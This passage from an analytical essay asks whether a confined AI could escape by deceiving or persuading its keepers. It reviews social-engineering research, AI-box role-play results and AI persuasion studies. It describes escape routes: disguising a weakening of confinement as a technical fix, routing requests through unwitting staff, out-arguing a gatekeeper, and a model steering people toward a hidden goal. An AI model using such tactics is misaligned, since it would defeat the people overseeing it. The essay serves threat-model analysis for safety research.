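| Authority | The target defers to someone's rank and doesn't check the request | A prison acts on an order with a judge's name on it |
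| Commitment | Having agreed once, the target wants to be consistent and stops treating each request as a new decision | An officer who supplied a pen supplies something bigger |
| Liking | The target gives a pleasant person the benefit of the doubt | Mitchell does favours for a man who flirts with her |
| Reciprocity | The target feels a debt and weighs that instead of the risk | A prisoner gives an officer something before asking for anything |
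| Scarcity | Fear of missing a chance cuts short the target's thinking | A buyer skips the usual checks because the offer ends today |
| Social proof | The target takes other people's behaviour as evidence that something is safe | A passer-by bets on a street card game because others seem to be winning |
| Unity | The target treats someone as "one of us" and relaxes | An employee helps a caller who talks like a colleague |

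Liking, reciprocity and commitment suit the set-up because a prisoner has time to build on them. A stranger usually has one email or phone call, so he is more likely to rely on authority, unity or a deadline.

*Understanding Scam Victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2011) derives a similar list from scams staged for television. Frank Stajano is a computer scientist at Cambridge, and Paul Wilson is a magician and expert on cheating. For the BBC programme *The Real Hustle*, Wilson and two colleagues recreated hundreds of scams on unsuspecting people, filmed them with hidden cameras, and then returned the money. Three of the paper's seven principles correspond closely to Cialdini's authority, social proof and scarcity. The other four are distraction, kindness, dishonesty, and need and greed.

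Distraction may matter most for people who guard things as a sideline to other work. People concentrate on what they are trying to get done and see security as an obstacle to it. Stajano and Wilson cite a company so anxious to fix its software before the year 2000 that it hired cheap programmers from abroad without considering whether one of them might plant a backdoor.

Strangers can exploit people's wish to help. In one scam, a woman stands beside a jacked-up car and asks a passing couple to change her tyre. While they work, she says she is freezing and asks if she can sit in their car. The man gives her the key so that she can turn on the heater, and she drives away. He would have refused to give his car to a stranger, but she asked only to sit in it.

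Need and greed covers anything the target badly wants, respectable or not. Tegmark's machine exploits it when it offers Steve his dead wife. Dishonesty is closer to the trainers' "lever", because victims who have joined in something illegal are afraid to go to the police.

Stajano and Wilson say that time pressure pushes people from careful reasoning to rules of thumb that are usually good enough. On authority, they cite the hacker Kevin Mitnick, who impersonated a policeman to a law enforcement agency. He concluded that the police and the military are easier targets than most because they respect rank so much. If he was right, a prison's chain of command would make some pretexts more effective.

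The evidence for all this is uneven. Cialdini did undercover research among salespeople, and Wilson copied scams that criminals use. These are good ways to learn which techniques professionals rely on, but they can't measure how much each technique adds, because nobody ran the same scam with and without, for example, the fake police badge. Stajano and Wilson acknowledge that their material began as a television show and not "as a controlled scientific experiment". Television producers also have little reason to show people who walk away, and Stajano and Wilson don't say how many did.

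In Stanley Milgram's experiments on authority in the 1960s, many volunteers gave what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. But they had come to a laboratory expecting to follow instructions, whereas an employee who receives an odd email is at his own desk and can ask a colleague about it. The evidence that liking, reciprocity and commitment influence prison staff is mostly trainers' lore and a few well-documented cases such as Mitchell's.

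### Asking for the keys

Jan-Willem Bullée, a researcher at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, tried pretexts on his own colleagues and counted the refusals. The research on prisons lacks such counts.

In one experiment, strangers visited almost 200 employees in their offices. Each stranger followed a script in which they described a problem, offered a solution and asked for the employee's office key. The University of Twente (2017) reported that 59% of employees handed it over. Some gave up a whole set that included their home and car keys.

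In one run of this experiment, with 118 employees, half of the 31 people playing the stranger also invoked authority, which made no significant difference. This was a rare direct test of one of Cialdini's principles, but a weak one, because with about 59 employees in each group it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Claiming authority may also have added little because a stranger who arrives with a problem and a ready solution already looks as if someone sent him.

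*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes another experiment, in which four callers rang 48 employees and told them that their computers were sending out spam. The callers asked them to fix this by downloading a program from an untrusted website and running it. Among employees who had not been warned about such tricks, 46.15% did so. That percentage would fit 12 people out of 26, or 6 out of 13, so one or two different decisions would have changed it noticeably. Bullée's own summary, CREST's *Psychological manipulation*, gives the figure as 40%.

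Bullée also emailed almost 600 employees to ask for personal details. The response rate was 19.3% when the email had a generic greeting and 28.9% when it used the employee's name, or roughly 140 people in total. An attacker who needs only one response could succeed with a far lower rate. Young employees with only a few years at the university were the most vulnerable, and short service was also common among the disciplined Texas prison staff.

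Most university employees don't expect an attack, and lending an office key may seem a small matter. Prison guards are supposed to be suspicious, and a request to unlock a cell would put most of them on alert. The results are therefore a better guide to how people treat requests that look harmless than to how guards treat suspicious ones. Talent also had little to do with the results, since the visitors followed a script and had no time to build a relationship.

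### Calls to the help desk

Criminals make such calls for profit. In early February 2026, a man called customer service at Odido, a Dutch telecom company, and claimed to be from the IT department. He said he had a problem to fix and the employee would have to log in to an internal system. According to rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland - Politie deelt stem van verdachte* (2026), he used so much internal terminology that the employee took him for a colleague.

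The employee typed a username and password into a copy of the login page, then entered a verification code, the extra step meant to make a stolen password useless. The caller said the problem was solved, and the two thanked each other and hung up. The caller's group could now get into the personal data of more than six million customers.

Police later released a recording of his voice. Hart van Nederland's *Herken jij deze stem?* (2026) quotes him ending by telling the employee, in Dutch, that there was nothing to worry about. This reassurance would have made the employee less likely to mention the call to anyone.

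Odido investigated on the day of the attack but concluded that nobody had taken customer data. The hackers told it otherwise two days later, according to NL Times' *Odido only noticed theft of 6.2 million people's data when hackers informed them* (2026). Moore's escape from Wandsworth also went unnoticed until his solicitors discovered it, and in Florida a victim's family alerted the prosecutor. An employee who believes he has dealt with a routine request has no reason to report it, so outsiders may discover the deception before the organisation does.

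Companies with far more security expertise, including Google and Cisco, have fallen for similar calls (Whittaker, 2026, *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*). Whittaker also says that the top telephone fraudsters don't use AI.

An attacker can also reverse the roles and call the help desk posing as a locked-out employee. Clorox, the bleach manufacturer, sued its IT contractor Cognizant in 2025 over a 2023 attack. According to Insurance Journal's (2025) account of the suit, call transcripts allegedly show support staff resetting passwords without asking for even an employee number. In one, the caller says he has no password and can't connect, and the agent offers to provide one. Cognizant rejects the blame and says Clorox hired it for a narrow range of help-desk work, which it performed reasonably. If the transcripts are accurate, the caller needed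 almost no cover story, because he was asking help-desk staff to do their usual job of getting people back into their accounts.

### Whom would a confined AI have to fool?

In Florida, the forgers first got their orders past a clerk's office, and the guards trusted the orders because the office had sent them. An AI developer likewise employs people who install software, move files and grant access. They may be less suspicious than the employee who can release the AI, and some may act on a request without knowing that it began with the AI. If one of them passes the request on, the next person is more likely to trust it because it came from a colleague.

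The request needn't sound like a request for release either. In 2025 a custodian at a New Orleans jail shut off the water to a cell with a clogged toilet, and ten men removed the toilet and crawled out through the wall behind it. *New Orleans jail worker gets 2.5 years in prison* (Brook, 2026) reports that, according to his lawyer, the custodian knew nothing of their plan. Tegmark's fishing rod is an imaginary example of the same thing. A rule of "never let it out" gives little protection if keepers can't tell which of their actions would let it out.

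A pretext works only if the target is mistaken about who is asking or why, and a well-confined AI might not meet that requirement. Moore could pose as a court clerk because he had a smuggled phone and because an email doesn't reveal that its author is in a cell. An AI whose words appear only in a window marked as its own can't pose as anyone else. It would need something like access to email, or employees who habitually paste its text into documents without saying where it came from.

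Hiding the reason for a request would be easier. The AI could present a change that weakened its confinement as an ordinary technical fix, like Vinge's captive with its "helpful advice". The Odido caller had to learn the company's vocabulary before he could sound like a colleague, but an AI that works with its developer's code and internal documents would already know the developer's vocabulary.

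## What have role-played escapes shown?

A pretext works on a keeper who doesn't realise he is helping the captive escape. The AI-box game tests a harder case, in which the keeper knows the captive wants to get out and has decided to refuse. One person plays a confined AI, another plays the gatekeeper, and they talk by text until the gatekeeper lets the AI out or the game ends.

Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing the AI-box game in 2002 to settle an argument. People kept telling him they would build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them it was friendly. He replied that it could manipulate them into releasing it, and they said they couldn't imagine anything even a superhuman AI could say to change their minds. Yudkowsky wrote on a mailing list that July that the point of the game was "to show that they are wrong". He had no superhuman AI to test them with, so he played the part himself.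 If an ordinary person could talk his way out, a much cleverer machine presumably could too.

### The rules

Yudkowsky's protocol makes the gatekeeper's job look easy. He can resist by arguing, being irrational, dropping out of character or repeating "no", but he must keep talking to the AI for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours. The AI character can promise or threaten anything within the story, but the person playing it can't offer real money or make real threats. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper releases it knowingly and voluntarily, so tricking him into typing the words doesn't count.

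Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper can't end the game early by declaring the AI destroyed. If he demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can reply "here it is", and within the story the cure works. If he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, an account of a lost game, would take a night to think over a real boxed AI's argument and ask other smart people about it, which the game doesn't allow.

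The gatekeeper also has sole power to release the AI, and the authority to do it. This leaves out committees and the "night janitor", an employee who could let the AI out but isn't authorized to. Disguised releases don't count either. Yudkowsky told another member of the mailing list that escaping by Trojan horse belonged in role-play for fun, where both sides should have a fair chance. The test didn't need to be fair, because finding that the AI player had no chance would answer the question.

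Real captives rely heavily on methods that these rules exclude. Joyce Mitchell helped Matt and Sweat escape but had no authority to free them, and the staff who released Neil Moore thought a court had granted him bail. Tavon White's gang paid its officers. Two hours is also much shorter than the nine months Matt had to work on Mitchell. But a gatekeeper can free the AI just by deciding to, while a prison officer usually can't free a prisoner that way. The rules make the captive's task harder in some ways and easier in others, so the share of games that the AI wins can't serve as an estimate of how often a real AI would get out.

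### The record

Yudkowsky played five games as the AI. In March 2002 Nathan Russell let him out, although refusing would have earned Russell $10, and in July David McFadzean did the same with $20 at stake. Yudkowsky (2002) explained in a message headed *Re: AI-Box Experiments* that the second game took about four hours because the AI player may go on for as long as the gatekeeper will listen. People later offered Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he won the first of three such games, lost the next two, and then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

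Other people took up the game, mostly members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. The most active was Tuxedage, who wrote about the game in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* and several other posts. Tuxedage tightened the rules so that gatekeepers couldn't browse the web during the game or type "k" after every message without reading it.

| AI player | Games | Releases | Money at stake |
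|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2002 | 2 | 2 | $10 and $20 |
| Yudkowsky, later games | 3 | 1 | Thousands of dollars |
| Tuxedage | 6 | 3 | In two of the losses, $300 to play and $750 for a win |
| Fjoelsvider, against Tuxedage | 1 | 0 | Not reported |
| pinkgothic | 1 | 1 | None reported |
| Ra | 1 | 1 | None |
| Double | 1 | 0 | None |
| An unnamed LessWrong member | 1 | 0 | Not reported |

The AI got out in eight of these 16 games, but that rate is almost certainly too high for the game in general, because a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to report. One commenter on *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, by a player called Datawitch, had won as gatekeeper without reporting it and wondered how many others had done the same. In 2013 Tuxedage knew of "many many" games and believed that only Yudkowsky and Tuxedage had ever won as the AI. There may have been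 an exception, because another LessWrong member recalled a series in which one AI player got out every time except against a fundamentalist Christian, who refused to discuss the matter past a certain point. The member called this memory "extremely fallible".

Some AI players played badly. In *Gatekeeper Victory AI Box Reflection*, Double describes threatening to send the gatekeeper hours of disgusting text unless he let the AI out. The gatekeeper replied "Acknowledged." Double was bluffing, had no other plan, and eventually forfeited. The threat depended on the rule that the gatekeeper must keep reading, and a commenter pointed out that a real keeper would turn away and call for someone to shut the AI down. The unnamed player's gatekeeper found the game uninteresting.

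### What happened in the games

Pinkgothic's is the only win that outsiders can examine, because pinkgothic published the log in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (2015). Part of the log was reconstructed from memory because the gatekeeper's computer restarted midway. The gatekeeper, Tarwedge, had played text role-playing games with pinkgothic for years. He put the AI's chance of winning at 0%.

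Tarwedge kept the AI busy answering his questions for about two hours. pinkgothic then made the main argument, that isolating a thinking being is cruel. The AI character began to worry that its makers had already wiped its memory and restarted it, perhaps many times, and begged Tarwedge to say they hadn't. He let it out after two hours and 32 minutes. He could have ended the game and won two minutes earlier, at the agreed minimum of two and a half hours, but he hadn't looked at the clock.

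As pinkgothic understood it, Tarwedge felt that he had run out of arguments for keeping the AI in, or had lost track of them. The rules let him refuse without giving a reason, but he had become absorbed in the conversation and, like most people in a discussion, felt some pressure to concede a point he couldn't answer. Friendship may have added to the pressure.

Datawitch was just as confident beforehand and at first saw no reason to play a game that seemed impossible to lose. The opponent, Ra, lived in the same house, and they played from separate rooms. Datawitch was exhausted and gave in after about four hours, and has kept the conversation secret.

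Two of Tuxedage's opponents were nearly as confident, and they won. In Tuxedage's account, a gatekeeper called Alexei gave the AI a 2% chance of winning, and an anonymous gatekeeper gave it less than 1%. Both were shaken afterwards. Alexei said he had come close to losing a couple of times and now thought Tuxedage would beat the average person 80% of the time. The anonymous gatekeeper said 90%. These estimates are only impressions, and they come from people who had each paid $300 for the experience. Tuxedage wondered whether they were convincing themselves that the money had been well spent.

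The anonymous gatekeeper had prepared by reading Tuxedage's write-ups of earlier games, which revealed enough for him to guess what was coming. He thought he might well have lost without them. He also used deception of his own to unsettle Tuxedage. He came to believe that the mental skills needed to resist Tuxedage had little to do with most forms of intelligence. If he was right, clever keepers may be no safer than others, and they may be more willing to get into an argument.

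SoundLogic, a gatekeeper who did release Tuxedage, later stopped standing by the decision and compared it to going through a "phase". A keeper's second thoughts can foil an escape that takes months and needs the keeper's help at several points, as when Mitchell never turned up with the car. But they come too late if the keeper has already released the captive with a single message.

### Objections

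Secrecy is the most common complaint. Yudkowsky didn't want readers to look over a transcript and say that they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". Pinkgothic's log did draw that reaction, with one of the first commenters saying they would never have done what Tarwedge did. But without a transcript, readers can't tell whether an AI player broke the rules or won by a method that no machine could use. In the LessWrong discussion *About the AI Box Experiment*, a sceptic refused to believe anything about the chats without seeing them, and another member replied that a log could be faked too.

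A trusted reader could settle some of this without publishing anything. Alexei read the log of the anonymous gatekeeper's game and confirmed that it was real and that both players had followed the rules. One of Datawitch's commenters suggested having a third party answer a few specific questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a bribe. Datawitch defends secrecy for a different reason than Yudkowsky does. Datawitch had said many things not meant for the forum, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

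A gatekeeper could also concede to publicize the danger of AI. Many of the players believe that other people underestimate this danger, and a report that someone talked his way out helps to make their case. An AI player might use this as an argument, although doing so would break the rule against real-world inducements. Yudkowsky says that he didn't bribe anyone or violate the spirit of the game, and that he "just did it the hard way", but his word is the only evidence for this. The objection is weaker against pinkgothic's win, because Tarwedge responds in the log to the argument about cruelty, and pinkgothic had expected to lose and was mainly playing for fun.

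The small stakes are a harder objection to answer. Hal Finney, a member of the 2002 mailing list, asked what the gatekeepers had imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that outsiders question them in public beforehand to find out how committed they were, and Yudkowsky liked the idea. Yudkowsky's own five games are too few to show whether gatekeepers hold out more when they have more money to lose. He won both games played for $20 or less and only one of three played for thousands of dollars, but if the stakes made no difference, both low-stakes games would still be among his three wins 30% of the time. The players also differed, because he chose the first two for their certainty that nothing could persuade them, whereas the later ones seemed mostly curious.

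After Datawitch's defeat, a commenter offered to play gatekeeper and bet at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. An AI player with a better than one in eleven chance of winning would profit on average. The commenter predicted that nobody would accept, and suspected that gatekeepers who lose don't take the game seriously enough.

Even with a bet of that size, the game leaves out most of what would matter in a real case. A real keeper might fear for his job, or for everyone's lives, which should make it easier to refuse. But the machine might really be able to cure his daughter's illness, whereas a cure in the game is only a line of text. Datawitch adds that a real keeper would have to hold out through an eight-hour shift every day, against something much more capable than Ra.

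The players were also self-selected. Gatekeepers volunteered, and some paid, to let a stranger spend hours trying to persuade them. Many came from a forum whose members pride themselves on changing their minds when they hear a good argument, which makes a gatekeeper easier to persuade. Alexei had thought before his game that a superhuman AI would have a 99% chance of beating him, so he already accepted most of what the game was supposed to prove. Friends may be easier to persuade than strangers, and the backstory the players agree on can also affect the result. An outside reviewer of pinkgothic's game accepted the win but disliked the agreed backstory, in which competent engineers had built the AI, because it might have made Tarwedge more trusting.

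Some critics compare the game to real prisons. One of Datawitch's commenters thought that prisoners and staff play out its core "a million times a day", and that the prisoners nearly always lose. Nobody has the numbers to confirm that, but it is probably true of direct requests for release. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that Byzantine Laser started on a games forum, Arenamontanus pointed out that a prisoner has to get past a system that can check an officer's decisions and punish disloyalty, while the AI player has to convince only one person. Byzantine Laser expected the AI to win much less often against three gatekeepers at once, but nobody in the thread had tested this.

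Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He only wanted to refute a sweeping claim by the people he was arguing with, and a few exceptions are enough for that. Tarwedge and Datawitch were certain that they would refuse, but they didn't. Alexei, who won, rightly concluded that being unable to think of an argument that would persuade you is a very poor guide to how likely you are to be persuaded. An AI developer therefore shouldn't rely on an employee's sincere promise that he would always say no. The games don't show how often such promises fail, or that a superhuman AI would always get out.

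### Language models as prisoner and guard

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had language models play both guard and prisoner in 2,000 conversations. They took inspiration from the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which college students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuses ended it. The prisoner wanted either an extra hour in the yard or help to escape, and the guard's goal was to maintain order. In each conversation, the guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine. The researchers also varied the personalities, making some guards abusive or respectful and some prisoners rebellious or peaceful.

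They tested five models and had to discard two, Mixtral and Mistral2, which failed in 73% and 91% of their conversations, for example because the prisoner began speaking as the guard. The other three gave these results:

| Model | Prisoner got yard time | Prisoner got help to escape | Prisoner never tried to escape | Success among those who tried (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 65% | 3% | 91% | about 37% |
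| Command-r | 51% | 5% | 68% | about 16% |
| Orca 2 | 23% | 6.5% | 48% | about 12% |

Llama 3's prisoner succeeded in only 3% of conversations, largely because in nine out of ten it never asked for what it wanted. When it did ask, it succeeded more than a third of the time, though that was only about six successes in 16 attempts. The guard's personality made a large difference. Among prisoners who tried to get what they wanted, an abusive guard cut the odds of success by more than three-quarters compared with a guard who had no assigned personality. A respectful guard facing a peaceful prisoner tripled those odds.

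These results provide very little evidence about human guards, and Campedelli and colleagues state that reproducing human behaviour was outside the scope of their work. A model playing a guard has no job to lose and no colleagues who might report it, and no real prisoner escapes if it agrees to open the door. It may give way because its developers trained it to be helpful. It may also be copying prison stories from its training data, in which guards grant yard time more readily than they hand over keys. Most of the successful prisoners got their way within their first three messages, which left no time for anything like a set-up. The models are also long out of date, and two of the five could not stay in character.

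A better experiment would put a current AI model in the box and use a human as gatekeeper, with enough money at stake for the human to care and a log that others could check. Nobody appears to have published a series of such games. The nearest substitute is research on how well AI changes people's minds on other subjects, such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

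## How well can today's AI systems sway people?

Most experiments on AI persuasion test whether an AI can get people to do something easier than letting a captive out. Researchers have an AI chat with people or write to them, then check whether those people change their opinion of a policy, give away money, install an app or click a link. These people usually have no particular reason to resist. The results are therefore a better guide to how much influence current systems have in general than to how a guard would respond.

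### Against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments that Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran with colleagues between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, to show how much ratings change without any attempt at persuasion.

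The researchers gave a lot of help to the 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, and could look up what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

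The effects below are in percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0 to 100 scale, after subtracting the drift in the control group.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |
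| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The AI moved people by about 13 points whichever group it competed against. Among the 275 humans in the first two experiments, the most persuasive had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, so there was no sign that even an exceptionally persuasive person could match the AI.

Keepers start out opposed to releasing the AI, so the people who disagreed at first are the most relevant. Of those who began by opposing the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Many of these people probably weren't strongly opposed, and somebody who starts at 45 out of 100 has to move only six points to become a supporter. A guard whose support for releasing the AI starts at 5 would still be at only 18 after an average shift. But a few people could change their minds completely without this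 being visible in the average, and one of them is enough if that person can release the AI.

Knowledge of the subject narrowed the AI's lead over humans only slightly, from 7.0 points among less informed people to 5.4 among better informed ones. Knowing a lot about AI may therefore protect an employee less than he expects.

### More claims, faster

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 percentage points (pp), with a margin of error from 1.7 pp in the debaters' favour to 1.6 pp in the AI's.

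The slower, restricted AI also made fewer claims. An automated fact-checker counted about 12 checkable claims per conversation from it and about 37 from the unrestricted AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variance in how far they moved people. This analysis put claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 10 claims to 20 corresponds to the same gain in persuasion as going from 20 to 40.

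The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did. People who received a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had "lied or made things up" (correlation of 0.05).

A close fit is weaker evidence when it covers only 13 groups, and the groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. The test of the restricted AI is stronger evidence because the researchers set the length and speed of its replies themselves, although they changed both at once. The researchers can't say why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or people might treat a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list might also be more likely to include the one argument that works on a particular person. A keeper could learn to ignore the number of claims,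 but would find it harder to resist an AI that keeps trying arguments until one works.

Vinge's fast-thinking captive would have a similar advantage. Tarwedge apparently released pinkgothic's AI because he had run out of counterarguments, and almost anyone could run out while trying to answer every claim from an AI that makes 37 in a quarter of an hour. Keepers could limit how much a confined AI writes, but they would lose much of its help, because a research plan or a working program doesn't fit in 50 words.

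Warmth didn't seem to make human persuaders more effective. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. This doesn't contradict what corrections trainers say about the set-up, because fourteen minutes is probably too short for a relationship to form.

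### Money, and what is left months later

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment gave them a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI got more people to donate, but most of the increase came from donors giving more.

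The canvassers worked by text, though they presumably do most of their fundraising face to face, where their voice and manner would help. But a confined AI would probably communicate by text too, so the AI's result is more useful here than the canvassers'.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Of the people in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. People from the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

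This fading would protect a keeper only against an escape that needs his help over several months, as Matt and Sweat's did. Even then, an AI that talks to the same employees every day could keep renewing its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

### A hidden goal

A captive may hide the wish to get out. Akbulut and colleagues tested how an AI with a hidden goal affects people. Many of their 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India discussed a choice with Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of steering them toward one option.

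Each participant chose between supporting and opposing a public policy, between a safe and a risky investment fund, or between two health supplements. People in the finance and health groups thought they were testing a new advice service. In one version, the researchers gave the model its goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In another, they told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. A comparison group read cards that favoured one side, which is a tougher comparison than a neutral chat because the cards were persuasive too.

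The table gives percentages calculated from the study's counts. "Changed sides" covers only people who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Outcome | Cards | AI with a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Finance: staked bonus money | 52% | 60% | 62% |
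| Policy: agreed to donate | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The AI did best in finance, where it changed both beliefs and what people did with their money. In policy, it changed beliefs and got more people to agree to sign a petition (about 40%, against 34% for the cards). The difference in donations could have been due to chance. In health, the AI changed more minds than the cards did only when the researchers told it to manipulate, and it made no clear difference to spending.

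The funds and the supplements were both fictitious, so people's lack of loyalty to them doesn't by itself explain why the AI did better with the funds and worst with the supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards, which posed as reviews from a focus group, were unusually convincing. They also think the model's safety training may have made its conversations about health dull, since people found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable on that subject. The ranking of the three subjects may therefore reflect the cards and the safety training as much as people's susceptibility. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. For all these reasons, it is hard to guess how the same model would do on a fourth subject, such as whether to relax a security rule.

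More frequent manipulation often brought no extra success. In the policy conversations, the researchers found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet the results did not differ significantly on any policy outcome. In the health conversations, the instructions to manipulate did improve the model's results. In finance, the instructions made people more likely to strengthen a choice they already favoured, but not significantly more likely to change sides.

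Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people who received them were less likely to move in the AI's direction. People were more likely to move when the AI attacked some other group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. These correlations are weak, and the model may have used fear mainly with people who were already resisting. Still, the more successful cues resemble Topham's "we" against "they", and a keeper who watches only for threats and alarming messages could miss them.

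### Persuasion nobody asked for

Keepers can't treat persuasion alone as a warning sign, because ordinary answers from AI models contain a lot of it. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The opening questions came from Reddit forums on marketing, politics, mental health and general explanations. One language model played the user, and another checked the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

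When nobody had told the models to persuade, 7,654 of their 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasion technique, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same questions. The gap is less worrying than it looks, because the list of techniques includes giving logical reasons, which appeared in 69% of the AI replies, and offering encouragement. A model could hardly give advice without using one. The Reddit users relied more on negative emotion and personal anecdotes, and only they made threats. The audit counted techniques in simulated chats, so it doesn't show whether the replies would change a real person's mind.

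The comparison with models told to persuade may be more useful to a keeper. Those models framed the issue to suit their case much more often, and they invited the user to reflect in under 4% of their replies, compared with about 21% of ordinary replies. A sudden drop in these invitations might be a warning sign, though a model hiding its aim could presumably still include a few.

### A week of friendship

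Prisoners usually begin by building a relationship with a guard, but none of these conversations gave an AI time to do that. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer with a seven-day experiment modelled on romance-baiting. In this fraud, criminals befriend or court someone online for weeks and then push a fake investment.

Participants agreed to text two new acquaintances on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each, and believed that both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The other was an AI, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that imitated how people text and denied being an AI if asked. Both kept the conversations platonic.

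On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI succeeded with ten of the 22 people in the analysis (46%), and the human partners succeeded with four (18%). With so few people, this gap would be statistically significant under McNemar's exact test for paired answers only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle, so some participants may have just preferred the AI's app.

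The evidence on trust is somewhat better. Participants scored the AI significantly higher than the human partners on questionnaires about trust and connection (p = 0.007 for the overall score), and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described its company as "almost addictive". It always showed interest in what they said, and when it made a mistake such as forgetting a name, they accepted an ordinary excuse. The human partners were university employees doing this as part of their jobs. As Gressel and colleagues acknowledge, these partners lacked a real scammer's months of practice and desperation, so the 18% figure for humans is weak evidence of what a skilled manipulator could achieve.

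The compulsory 15 minutes are closer to conditions in a prison than to those of a scam. The researchers count them as a limitation because a real victim can ignore a stranger's messages, but an officer can't ignore the prisoners on his wing, and an employee who works with a confined AI has to read what it writes. The request also resembled the first favours in a set-up, since it was small and seemed harmless.

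The experiment stopped before the later steps that a set-up depends on. Installing an app broke no rule, so it gave the AI nothing to hold over anyone, and the researchers didn't test whether the same people would go on to do something riskier. A week is also very short for a set-up. Unlike the participants, a keeper would know from the start that his new friend was an AI. Some participants suspected it during the week, but nearly all of those talked themselves out of it. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one.

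Professional scammers seem to use AI for only part of the job. The same researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT every day, mostly to translate, polish and draft messages. But the gangs left the last stage, in which the victim hands over serious money, to senior human specialists, who have to improvise when a victim resists. The gangs may just be cautious, and models have improved since. Even so, they had a strong financial interest in judging this correctly, and they thought it was easier to automate winning a victim's trust than getting the victim to hand over the money.

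### AI-written phishing

Phishing emails use a false pretext to get someone to click on a link, and the sender needs no relationship with the target. Three recent trials measured how often people click when an AI writes the emails.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, compared four kinds of email on 101 participants, with about 25 in each group. (Spear phishing is phishing tailored to the recipient.) The click rate was 12% for a control email, 54% for one by human experts, 54% for one that an AI had researched and written by itself, and 56% for one that an AI had written with human help. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a large advantage for either the AI or the experts, but both clearly beat the control email.

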